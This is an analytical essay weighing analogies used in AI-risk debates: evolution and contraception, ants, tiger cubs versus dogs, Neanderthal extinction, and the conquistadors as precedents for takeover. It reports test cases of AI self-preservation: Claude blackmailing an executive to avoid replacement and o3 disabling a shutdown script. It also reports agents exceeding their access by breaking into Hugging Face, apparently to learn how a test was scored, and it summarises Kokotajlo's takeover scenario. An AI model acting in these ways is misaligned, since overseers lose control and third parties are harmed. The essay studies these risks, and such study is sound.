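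Summarising the disagreement, Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting the objectives right, and that Russell would not be when the remaining 0.1% was an existential risk. LeCun has since gone further than safeguards. Futurism reported that he expects AI assistants to have built-in drives to submit to people, as evolution built drives for dominance and submission into humans. Such a drive would solve the problem if developers knew how to install it reliably, but his prediction doesn't include a method for doing so.

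In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects to the word "goal" itself. He distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which persist across situations and come with a deep urge to stay alive, from the narrow targets that people program into machines. A chess program "wants" to win, but it doesn't resist being unplugged a move before checkmate. He thinks developers should keep machines' goals conditional and time-limited, so that a machine pursues a task only while it is running and always subject to new instructions.

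The chess program is a good example of a goal that doesn't lead to self-preservation, but it is an easy case. It models only the chessboard, so it couldn't protect itself even if that would help it win. An AI agent that reads email and runs commands on a computer can find out that someone plans to switch it off, and may be able to prevent it. Boudry's proposal would still help, but developers would have to get such an agent to obey the condition as well as carry out the task.

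### What tests of AI systems have found

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a test in which AI models handled email for a fictional firm. In the best-known version, Claude learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Models from other companies did the same.

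Boudry objects to reading this as self-preservation for two reasons. First, the scenario was so contrived that every detail pointed towards blackmail, with fictional colleagues mourning the coming shutdown. Second, language models learn from human writing, so a model in a story about office intrigue will continue it as a scheming human would. On this account, Claude was playing a role. But when Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it resorted to blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it stated that it was a test. If it had been playing along with an obvious fiction, we would expect roughly the opposite. However, what a model writes about its beliefs may not reveal what caused its behaviour.

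Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test in 2025. It gave models maths problems and told them that a script would shut down the computer before they finished. OpenAI's o3 model often disabled the script, and occasionally did so even when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then found, using the same set-up, that the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems. They thought the models had been confused about which instruction mattered more. Palisade later reported that several newer models still sometimes interfered with the shutdown when the instructions forbade it.

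This is fairly close to Russell's coffee robot. The models may have had no preference about being switched off and simply tried to finish the maths. That should reassure anyone worried that AI systems have a survival instinct, but according to the instrumental argument, danger starts in exactly this way, with a system that is only trying to complete its task.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described the incident that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that they mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring worked. A reader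 commenting on Boudry's essay cited the incident as evidence of "functional self-preservation". METR's finding supports the narrower claim that the agents crossed a boundary to get information and access because these would help with an assigned task.

That is instrumental behaviour outside a staged story, and it harmed a real company. But the test was about hacking, so the agents were already looking for ways to break into things, and they were aiming for a good score in one evaluation. None of these cases shows an AI system that keeps a goal of its own from one task to the next and collects power to serve it. But they make it hard to argue that a machine must evolve before it will work against the people in charge of it. Boudry himself thinks current agents' ability to imitate scheming is reason enough not to give them unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

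### Builders and ants

Instrumental goals explain why a machine might resist people who get in its way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worries just as much about people who merely happen to be where the machine wants to build something. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, the institute's president, argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, every human being will die. Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* discusses an interview about the book in which Yudkowsky compared people to ants on a building site: "we're not trying to kill the ants; we're trying to build a skyscraper".

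The builders harm the ants without hostility, as loggers harm gorillas when they clear forests. Using this comparison to predict what an AI would do requires three assumptions: that the AI would want the land, energy or materials that people live on, that it would care about people as little as builders care about ants, and that it would have no better option than to take what it wanted. The ant example illustrates these assumptions but provides no evidence that they are true of AI.

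The computer scientist Cal Newport complains instead that Yudkowsky spent the interview on what a superintelligence would do and never explained how anyone would make one. He likens this to a talk on fences for cloned tyrannosaurs, given to scientists who can't clone a dinosaur. The objection would be fair against someone who used the ant comparison to show that superintelligence is coming. But it doesn't affect what such a machine would do if someone built it, and discussing precautions is sensible while companies are spending billions on building one.

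Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, disputes the assumption that the AI would have no better option than taking what it wants. When someone suggests that an AI might trade with people instead of killing them, a common answer is that "we don't trade with ants". Grace (2023) thinks ants could offer us something useful, mostly work, and that nobody can take an ant's work by force. She therefore rejects the reasons most people would give for why we don't trade with ants, which are that ants are too weak and stupid to have anything we want, or that we could just take it if they did.

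Grace estimates what the work would cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a colony of a million needs about 2 kilograms, or roughly $3 worth of sugar. She rounds this up to $5 to give the ants an incentive. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass in about three weeks, or about 70 grams a day. She guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than 50 grams. Five dollars a day is much cheaper than a human cleaner. Ants would be more useful still inside pipes or on the outsides of skyscrapers, where people find it hard to work.

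We don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it. Some deals would need very little communication. If we could get ants to understand that leaving the kitchen would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. AI systems and people can already talk to each other, so Grace concludes that the main obstacle to trading with ants would not exist between us and an AI.

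This part of her argument seems right, and it rules out the simplest version of the ant comparison. Grace points out that trade doesn't require sharing all of the other party's ideas, so we might still be able to trade with an AI whose ideas were far beyond ours. A dog understands very little of what a shepherd is thinking and is still extremely useful to him. Ants may fail to communicate because they can't think flexibly enough to follow an agreement, in which case communication isn't a separate obstacle. But people can follow agreements, so this difference from ants is also in our favour.

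Being able to trade with AI would not necessarily keep people safe, however. Grace admits that AI systems may eventually do everything people do, but better. Economists would answer that trade can still benefit both sides, because each can concentrate on what it gives up least to produce. But that theory doesn't guarantee that the weaker side earns enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but people stopped using most of them because their work was no longer worth their feed.

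Another difference is that Grace is thinking of the ants' labour, which they have to provide willingly, while the builders in Yudkowsky's example want the ground under the nest, which they can take without the ants' cooperation. Communication still helps, because ants that understood a warning could move to the next field, and warning them might be cheaper for the builders than poisoning them. People could move too if the AI wanted one valley or desert. If it wanted most of the Earth's surface or sunlight, they would have nowhere to go, and their safety would depend on whether the AI cared about them or whether they could still stop it.

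### If ants had designed us

Most people who use the ant comparison put humans in the position of the ants and ask what the stronger party would do. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer also assumes that alignment is technically possible and that the ants have succeeded in making humans serve them. He writes seven short memoirs by humans who are loyal to ants in different ways, and asks whether any of these arrangements would be good for the ants by the ants' own standards.

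In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters. The humans do only what ants can understand, so they never develop a theory of disease, and when an infection arrives they watch the colonies collapse. In the second, the humans are freer, but their reward is the satisfaction of killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the nests. Some ants die as a result. The ants couldn't have foreseen this and can't understand it afterwards, because they have no concept of a farm.

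Conitzer then tries restrictions that resemble real proposals for AI, and in each case the colonies still die even though the restriction works as intended. In the first, humans may study in their spare time but must keep to their old duties, so they identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it. If they may only give information, they can tell ants where to find food but can't explain infection. If they may take only actions that ants would recognise, they can steer a sick ant away from the nest but can't use a fungicide.

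In the last two memoirs, humans have much more freedom. In one, they may do anything except change the ants' way of life, and they end up filling other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting the ants. In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and decides that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that there is a right answer, since an ant that understood physics would no longer be much like an ant.

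Even if an AI had no bad motives, people may be unable to say what they want from it because they can't imagine its options. The thought experiment is about this problem. Conitzer grants that the comparison has several flaws, including that ants couldn't have aligned anyone and that humans and ants both evolved. He thinks these flaws don't matter because he is asking what success would look like, not how to achieve it.

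Conitzer acknowledges that the gap between ants and humans matters. If the best AI understood every subject only as well as a brilliant person could after a lifetime of study, people could, with effort, follow its explanations and take part in its decisions. But he doubts that human understanding is unlimited, and points out that a century of quantum physics hasn't given people a good intuition for it. Grace's argument still applies, because people, unlike ants, can ask what a fungicide is for and refuse permission until they get a good answer. That wouldn't cover everything a superintelligence might do, but it would save much of what is lost in the first five memoirs.

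### Tiger cubs and golden retrievers

Other comparisons use animals that people raise. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI risk, once compared building AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, an idea she had heard on a podcast about art. The animal may be cute while it is small, but it is fundamentally unlike you, and once grown it could tear off your face, however well you raised it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, compares people to the owner of a very cute tiger cub, who should worry unless he can be sure that it won't want to kill him later.

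Both comparisons make the reasonable point that a creature's good behaviour while it is weak is poor evidence of how it will behave when it is strong. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and its economic effects, asked why Cotra chose a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. A retriever puppy is also cute and not human, but it usually grows into a friendly dog. Barnett accepts that the chimpanzee comparison shows misalignment is possible, but he doesn't think it gives any reason to believe misalignment is likely, because the outcome depends on which animal is chosen.

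The two animals differ in their breeding. Taming changes one animal through its experience, while domestication changes what a whole line of animals inherits. A hand-reared tiger is tame at best, and its cubs will be as wild as any others. An experiment begun in 1959 by the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev shows how much breeding can change animals. He and his colleague Lyudmila Trut took foxes from fur farms and bred only the tamest few in each generation. They didn't train the foxes and kept human contact short, so that any change would come from inheritance. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups were eager for human company, whimpering for attention and licking people like dogs. After about forty years of breeding, the figure was 70 to 80%.

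Raising a wolf by hand is not enough on its own to make it behave like a dog. Researchers in Budapest reared wolves and dogs in similar ways and then gave them a food container they couldn't open. The dogs soon looked round at the person behind them, while the wolves mostly kept trying on their own.

AI training resembles breeding in that it changes what produces behaviour. When developers reward a behaviour, they change the numbers inside the system that produce everything it does, whereas a tiger's keeper can only add experiences to a brain that evolved for hunting. Developers also decide which systems to copy and which to abandon. Boudry concludes in *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* that people might shape AI as they bred dogs, by selecting for helpfulness and against aggression.

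But the retriever is reassuring partly because of things that AI systems lack. People have lived with adult dogs for thousands of years and know what they are like, whereas nobody has met a superintelligence. A dog also can't work out that a breeder is watching and change its behaviour, while Claude's behaviour in the blackmail test varied with whether it described the situation as a test. Retrievers sometimes bite, and people put up with this because a retriever is weaker than its owner. Dog breeding has therefore never had to produce an animal that would be safe with power over us.

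### Who does the selecting

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that people will stay in the position of the breeder. He argues that competition between companies already exposes AI systems to natural selection, which tends to produce selfish creatures. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and their offspring inherit those differences. In his view, AI systems meet these conditions because there are many of them, some do better in the market, and developers copy the features of the ones that do.

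Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that meeting the conditions isn't enough, since a flock of sheep under a farmer's control meets them too. The outcome depends on how blind the process is. Wild species inherit from their parents and mostly change in small steps, while AI developers borrow ideas from rivals, replace whole designs at once, and have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. The more foresight developers have, the less reason we have to expect the ruthless creatures that blind selection produces. A company that sells assistants has good reason to select for obedience, because few customers would pay for a selfish assistant.

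Competition could still favour systems that only seem obedient, since customers and developers judge what they can see. Boudry accepts this in *What Does AI Want?*, where he notes that dog breeders also chose by outward behaviour and knew nothing about genes for most of history. That method worked for dogs, but it might work less well for systems that can detect when someone is judging them.

Both sides agree that the danger would be much greater if AI systems began to copy themselves without human control. In a 2026 paper on this risk, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose what reproduces, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which whatever copies itself best becomes common (Quillette, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, 2026). Blind selection readily produces things that are hard to get rid of, and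 smallpox is the only human infectious disease that people have eradicated. Like a virus, a self-copying program could become a lasting nuisance without superhuman intelligence.

They disagree about how close this is. Boudry, who also wrote the Quillette essay, thinks today's systems are thoroughly domesticated. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that a threat of serious or irreversible damage justifies precautions before anyone is certain. Boudry counters that precaution can also do harm, and blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution. Even so, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone defines it in measurable terms.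 Such measurements seem more useful than arguing about whether AI is a dog or a wolf, because a regulator could check whether a system can copy itself, keep changes and spread without permission.

### Contraception and the goals of training

Soares and Yudkowsky compare the natural selection that shaped humans with the process developers use to train AI. They use the comparison to ask whether training for a goal produces a mind that has that goal, not to claim that AI systems will compete to survive.

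Soares called human evolution the central analogy in his account of how AI goes wrong. Natural selection favored traits that increased inclusive genetic fitness, which is biologists' term for how many copies of an individual's genes survive, including copies carried by relatives. This went on for hundreds of millions of years, yet the humans it produced don't care about inclusive genetic fitness, and hardly anyone had heard of it before the twentieth century. People want sex, tasty food, affection and respect instead, because those wants usually led to descendants among our ancestors.

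People's desires led to the outcomes natural selection had favoured while people had few ways of separating the two. Then humans became clever enough to invent contraception, which allows sex without children, and sweeteners, which taste like sugar without supplying its energy. The intelligence that evolved for life in small bands also worked for chemistry and space travel, but in these new conditions people's desires led to those outcomes much less reliably.

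Soares compares natural selection to AI training, in which developers repeatedly adjust a system. Both processes keep whatever works at the time, regardless of why it works. A system might therefore score well because it wants what its developers want, or because it wants something else that happened to go along with high scores. Soares expects that a system will eventually be able to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, far outside the situations it was trained on. With many new options, it would pursue whatever it really wants, and its good behaviour would prove shallow.

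Yudkowsky and Soares develop the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and stress how unpredictable the result would be. Someone who knew only that natural selection favored ancestors who found energy-rich food would hardly have predicted that their descendants would make a sweetener with no energy in it. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's eventual preferences would be just as odd, and that very few odd preferences are best satisfied by a world with happy humans in it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that AIs are "grown rather than crafted" and that he already sees signs of "weird alien drives" that nobody asked for.

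Contraception is good evidence that a process can select very hard for one thing, in this case reproduction, and produce minds that want something else. This counts against the common assumption that an AI system must want whatever its developers rewarded. How strongly it does so depends on how similar AI training is to evolution.

Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, argues that the comparison matches up the wrong things. In Soares's account, the ancestral environment corresponds to training and the modern world to use after training. But no individual trained in the first and then moved to the second. People in each period learned throughout their lives from the rewards and surprises of their own environment, so Pope describes them as two separate training runs. If a company trains one copy of an untrained system on chess and another on poker, we should expect them to behave differently,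 and the difference doesn't show that either departed from its training. Pope thinks learning within a single human lifetime is a better comparison for training an AI.

Someone defending Soares could answer that Pope has only moved the problem. Each person does learn afresh, but natural selection fixed the starting point long ago, including what feels good and what hurts. Selection shaped those built-in rewards in one environment, and they now operate in another. If those rewards are the counterpart of the trained system, there is a single training run followed by a change of conditions, as Soares's argument requires. People also don't have to grow up with contraception to use it. Women who took the pill when it went on sale in 1960 had grown up without it, and they didn't need to learn new desires before they found it useful.

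Pope could accept this and still deny that it tells us much about AI. A human's built-in rewards only set up learning, which then produces most of what the person knows and wants. In AI training, developers adjust the finished system's behaviour directly, with no genome in between. They can also write down what they want and train on the description. Humans evolved without any description of inclusive genetic fitness, so they could hardly have adopted it as a goal. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people value, so it at least has the concepts, though it may not share any of the values.

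So the evolution analogy supports the claim that training a system for a goal doesn't guarantee that it will have that goal, but Pope's reply gives good reason not to estimate a probability from the analogy. The risk then depends largely on whether developers can still correct a system once its unwanted goals become visible. Soares doubts they can, because he expects the leap in ability to expose those goals and make the system too capable to correct at the same time. If abilities grow gradually instead, people should see smaller versions of the problem first, as they did with the shutdown scripts and the attack on Hugging Face, and have a chance to learn from them.

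## Neanderthals and conquered societies: how one group displaces another

Gradual change doesn't always give people a chance to learn from it. Neanderthals were humans who lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after sharing a continent with modern humans for thousands of years. Some of the last Neanderthals lived in small groups in what is now southern Spain. According to Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?*, they probably never realised they were among the last of their kind.

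Neanderthals show what a small lead in ability can do better than gorillas do, because they were much closer to humans. They made sophisticated tools, buried their dead and survived ice-age winters in Siberia. Their disappearance took far longer than a lifetime, so no band of hunters could have planned it. The Aztecs and Incas were closer still to the Spanish invaders who conquered them in the sixteenth century, because both sides belonged to the same species. The Spanish did plan their conquests, but they had very few soldiers.

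### What happened to the Neanderthals

*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) sorts the explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance into four groups. Neanderthals may have been too few and too scattered to last. Changes in climate or new diseases may have killed them. Modern humans may have outcompeted them for food and land. Or modern humans may have absorbed them by having children with them. More than one of these explanations could be true.

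Researchers disagree about when Neanderthals disappeared and how long they overlapped with modern humans in Europe. Most think Neanderthals disappeared between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, but a site in the Urals may be evidence that some survived several thousand years longer. The lowest estimates of the overlap are 5,000 to 6,000 years, while many researchers assume at least 10,000 to 15,000. DNA shows that the two groups had already interbred more than 200,000 years ago.

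Researchers agree more about numbers, often putting the Neanderthal population at a few thousand, although some estimates go up to 70,000. Amadei and colleagues take modern humans to have been ten to a hundred times as numerous. A small population is in danger even if nobody threatens it, because relatives have children together, some adults never find a partner, and bad luck, such as too few girls being born, can wipe out a whole group. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) modelled these three dangers in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* and found they might be enough to explain the extinction, even if Neanderthals had the same mental and social abilities as modern humans and never competed with them.

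Small changes in births could have had the same result. Popular Archaeology's *Declining fertility rates may explain Neanderthal extinction, suggests new model* reports that in another 2019 model, from *Living on the edge*, an 8% fall in fertility led to extinction within 4,000 years. The researchers explored what could have happened and did not claim to have found the cause. In 2021, *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* reported that specialists saw demography as the main factor.

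DNA studies published in 2026 partly support this. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* traces most late Neanderthals in Europe to one group that lived in south-western France about 65,000 years ago. The team compared 59 sequences of mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers, and found that late Neanderthals from Spain to the Caucasus were genetically very similar. Cosimo Posth, the senior author, told Live Science (*'Major disruption in Neanderthal history'*) that this lack of diversity would have made them less able to survive changes in climate, though he doesn't think their extinction had a single cause.

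However, inbreeding can't explain every local disappearance. *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) describes a study of 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France between 49,000 and 40,000 years ago. The researchers found almost no mating between close relatives, even first cousins. One of them, Benjamin Peter, said this population did not seem to be dying out, but it disappeared soon afterward.

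Climate alone also doesn't easily explain why Neanderthals disappeared. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia*, a 2024 study, estimates how much land had a climate that suited them. The area was small when they disappeared, but it had been about as small roughly 65,000, 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, and they had survived each time. The obvious difference the last time was that modern humans had arrived. *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) found that the two groups lived in similar environments in similar ways, and attributed the extinction to competition.

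Competition and small numbers are compatible explanations for the Neanderthals' extinction. A cold spell might shrink a Neanderthal population, which would normally spread out again when the weather improved, but could not because other people were now hunting in the empty valleys. RexMolón's *Extinción de los neandertales* reports a study that proposes something similar, in which modern humans made it harder for Neanderthals to recover and for their groups to stay in contact. A model of only births and deaths would record this as a demographic failure, even though competition caused it.

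Modern humans and Neanderthals interbred. About 2% of the DNA of people whose ancestry lies outside Africa comes from Neanderthals, and different people carry different pieces. Amadei and colleagues ask whether interbreeding alone could have made the Neanderthals disappear, using a model in which nobody fights, starves or has any advantage. A Neanderthal community stays the same size, and modern human newcomers periodically replace a fraction χ of its breeding adults. After j rounds, the Neanderthal share of the community's genes is (1 − χ)ʲ. If χ is one-fifteenth, 77 rounds reduce that share to about 0.5%, which takes about 11,500 years at one round every 150 years.

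This shows that absorption could have been enough, but evidence from the last Neanderthals suggests otherwise, at least in north-western Europe. DNA from a recent ancestor comes in long unbroken stretches, which get shorter with each generation. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* reports a search for such stretches of modern human DNA in ten Neanderthals. Recent mixing should have left several longer than one centimorgan, a unit of genetic length, but the longest was 0.41 centimorgans. Early modern humans found in Romania and Bulgaria, however, did have recent Neanderthal ancestors. Amadei and colleagues accept that some late Neanderthals had less modern human ancestry than their model predicts, and think barriers between groups may have made the mixing uneven.

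### Losing one per cent a generation

A small disadvantage can displace a group if it lasts long enough. Suppose two groups start out equal in size, and one shrinks by 1% relative to the other each generation. After 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, it is 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134 times the size of the other and makes up about 12% of the total. If the relative loss is 2% each generation, it makes up less than 2% of the total after the same period.

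| Generations | Years (25 per generation) | Share after losing 1% each time | Share after losing 2% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 750 | 43% | 35% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 27% | 12% |
| 200 | 5,000 | 12% | 2% |

If a group of 500 people shrinks by 1% in a generation, it loses five people, and nobody would notice that among the ordinary deaths from hunger, cold and childbirth. Neanderthals could have been almost as good as modern humans at everything and still have nearly vanished while the two groups shared Europe.

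Archaeologists often cite a 1989 model by Ezra Zubrow that gives a much faster result. In it, a difference of about 2% in mortality drives the Neanderthals extinct in about 30 generations, or roughly a thousand years. But in the table, a group that loses 2% per generation still has 35% of the total after 30 generations. Falling from 50% to 1% in that time takes a loss of about 14% per generation. So the 2% must apply over a period shorter than a generation, or the model must include something that speeds up the decline. Anyone who quotes Zubrow's figure to show what a tiny disadvantage can do should say what the 2% is a percentage of.

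The simple calculation is weak because it assumes the disadvantage never changes. Real groups have good and bad centuries, copy each other's tools and move to places where they do better. A group whose 1% disadvantage sometimes becomes a 1% advantage may never be displaced.

With AI, the compounding could be much faster, because developers release new systems every few months and can copy them in minutes. If companies run by AI systems and companies run by people each started with half of an economy, and the AI-run companies grew 10% a year faster, the human-run companies would have about 2% of the economy after 41 years. People with 2% of a much larger economy might still be richer than they are now, because an economy can grow, whereas two bands hunting in the same valley compete for a fixed number of deer. People would be in danger if the AI systems also competed with them for something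 that can't grow, such as land, or if 2% of the economy gave them too little power to protect what they had.

### Neanderthals and the argument from trade

Some people doubt that a powerful AI would attack humans, because violence is risky and trade is profitable. In one online debate, a writer argued that AI systems would lose something by fighting, might well lose more than they gained, and would have no single AI in charge of them all. A commenter replied that the same was true of modern humans, who were divided and often fought each other, and that Neanderthals could fight back and might have been safer to trade with. The Neanderthals still died out, which the commenter attributed largely to modern humans.

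The first writer replied that a less intelligent population does sometimes die out because a more intelligent one lives alongside it. He had been arguing against the separate claim that this happens by default unless the more intelligent population shares the other's values. He also thought the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent was weak.

He is right that the Neanderthals support only the weaker claim. They are one case, and the earlier history of the two groups complicates it. Modern humans had reached the eastern Mediterranean more than 100,000 years ago, but Amadei and colleagues note that researchers now think those early lineages died out. Neanderthals outlasted them. We would not expect this if modern humans were more intelligent and greater intelligence settled these encounters by default.

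But the commenter has found a gap in the argument from trade. The losses expected from fighting give a stronger group a reason not to attack, but not a reason to stop hunting the other group's deer or settling in its valleys. If competition displaced the Neanderthals, it could have done so without any violence. Similarly, a promise of peace from AI systems wouldn't settle who gets the land and electricity.

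Trade could still protect people in ways that it couldn't protect Neanderthals, who could not make an agreement that covered a continent or appeal to a court when someone broke it. People have property law, contracts and governments, which already restrain companies much stronger than any customer. How much this helps depends on whether AI systems would have to obey those institutions or could eventually run them. It also depends on whether people would have anything worth buying, which was the problem in the earlier argument about trading with ants.

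The commenter's analogy also depends on why the Neanderthals disappeared, because the four explanations carry over to AI very differently.

| Main cause of the disappearance | Would it apply to humans and AI? |
|---|---|
| A small, scattered population | Hardly, since there are eight billion people |
| A worse climate | Only if the AI's own activity changed the climate or the land |
| Competition for food and land | Yes, if AI systems need land, energy or materials that people also need |
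| Absorption through interbreeding | There is no clear counterpart |

The Neanderthals are not yet a clear precedent for AI, because specialists still disagree about whether they died out mainly from competition with modern humans or because there were so few of them. The analogy is much better if competition was the main cause. Otherwise, the Neanderthals were already in trouble before modern humans arrived, and we can learn little about AI from their extinction.

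Through interbreeding, some Neanderthals became ancestors of people alive today, and part of what disappeared was a separate way of life and a recognisable body. Humans and AI systems can't have children together, so if AI displaced humanity, humans couldn't partly survive in this way. Some people hope that humans and machines will merge instead. In a 2017 blog post that AI Impacts quotes, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called a merger "probably our best-case scenario" and suggested that it might involve electrodes in the brain or simply close friendship with a chatbot. The friendship would pass nothing on to anyone's descendants. Electrodes might change what humans are, but they wouldn't give humans and machines shared grandchildren, who gave Neanderthals and modern humans a stake in the same families.

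### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The Neanderthals disappeared slowly, but European conquerors sometimes took control of a society within a few years. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses three of these conquerors to argue that an AI would not need overwhelming power to take over the world.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace and for a while ruled through him. He then defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him, and recruited the survivors. In 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan rose up and drove him out with heavy losses. He returned the next year with a large army of native allies and took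 the city.

Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. A civil war had just ended, and an epidemic had swept through the empire. Pizarro persuaded the emperor to meet him, ambushed his escort, held him hostage for months and then killed him. He then ruled through other Inca leaders. One, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake Cuzco, the capital.

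Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, set out to capture the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade, usually with only about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannons, and neither civil war nor epidemics helped him.

Kokotajlo doubts that technology explains all this. He doesn't think 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons, trained them and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better. He suggests that the Europeans also had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy, which they got from practice. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had been building forts around Africa for a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with invaders of this kind.

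Kokotajlo concludes that an AI with a moderate lead in several skills might be able to take over, even if it started with few resources and had neither miraculous weapons nor the ability to persuade anyone of anything. He imagines a conflict between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. The group with the advisers wins, but by the end the advisers are in charge and use the humans who obey them to control the rest.

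Kokotajlo stresses in the essay that he isn't a historian. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read some history books and that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

### Smallpox, allies and failed expeditions

Many historians give disease a larger role than Kokotajlo does. Alfred Crosby, who did much to draw attention to the subject in the 1970s, argued that Old World germs were among the Europeans' greatest advantages, because people in the Americas had no immunity to them. An epidemic, probably of smallpox, seems to have killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac a few years before Pizarro's invasion, and the civil war began as a fight between two of his sons. In Mexico, smallpox killed the new Aztec emperor in 1520, while Cortés was preparing to return.

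Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés had seized the first emperor, that it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that disease can't explain Afonso's victories. These are reasonable points about who won the battles, but a disease that throws a whole region into chaos can help an invader even if it also kills his allies. Kokotajlo grants that if disease mattered a lot, the lesson would be that a small group with moderate advantages can dominate a much larger region in a time of disruption. That conclusion is more limited but still not comforting, because AI could itself cause disruption.

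Native allies mattered even more. At the final siege of Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so the Spanish made up about 1% of the attacking army or less. The historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) argues that native people did most of the fighting, for reasons of their own. The people of Tlaxcala, Cortés's main allies, had been at war with the Aztecs for generations and saw the Spanish as useful foreigners who had joined their side.

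*Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025) describes the conquest of Mexico as about 400 Spanish soldiers, later more than 1,000, subjugating an empire of about 6 million. This is the usual account, and it makes the Spanish look almost superhuman because it leaves out allies such as Tlaxcala. The allies' role makes Kokotajlo's scenario of humans with AI advisers more plausible, since it shows how a small force can exploit other people's quarrels. But relying on allies also made the Spanish vulnerable, and Cortés would probably have lost if Tlaxcala had turned him away after he fled the capital. An AI that relied on human allies could fail in the same way, although people might accept an attractive offer. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to accept, and the Spanish later broke their agreements.

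Conquest also took longer than the famous dates suggest. Tenochtitlan fell in about two years, but by Kokotajlo's own account the Spanish did not fully control Peru until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. People who lost an early battle often had decades to learn. Manco Inca's men used captured Spanish weapons and horses, but by then the Spanish held the capital, had native allies and could bring in more soldiers by sea.

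Quite a few expeditions failed, which weakens Kokotajlo's reply to the objection that he simply picked three winners. He argues that three such successes came from one small region in one short period, without many failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico. Starting in 1539, Hernando de Soto took some 600 men through what is now the south-eastern United States, lost about half of them and founded no colony. Afonso himself failed to capture Aden in 1513, so the Portuguese never closed the Red Sea to their rivals.

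A reference class is the full set of comparable cases used to estimate how often an outcome occurs. For small European forces far from home, it would include these failures along with the three successes. Kokotajlo claims only that such conquests are "occasionally possible", and one clear success is enough to prove that. Anyone using them to estimate the likelihood of an AI takeover would need the full reference class, and would also have to explain why sixteenth-century conquests are a good guide to how AI would behave.

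### Aztecs and guns

Yudkowsky and Soares also use the conquest of Mexico in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say it's impossible to predict how a superintelligence would kill us, because it would probably use technology that we didn't know was possible. Transformer's *Book Review* quotes their comparison: "like the Aztecs facing down guns". The Spectator's *The end is nigh* describes a story in the book about Aztecs who wait confidently for the Spanish because they have never heard of guns.

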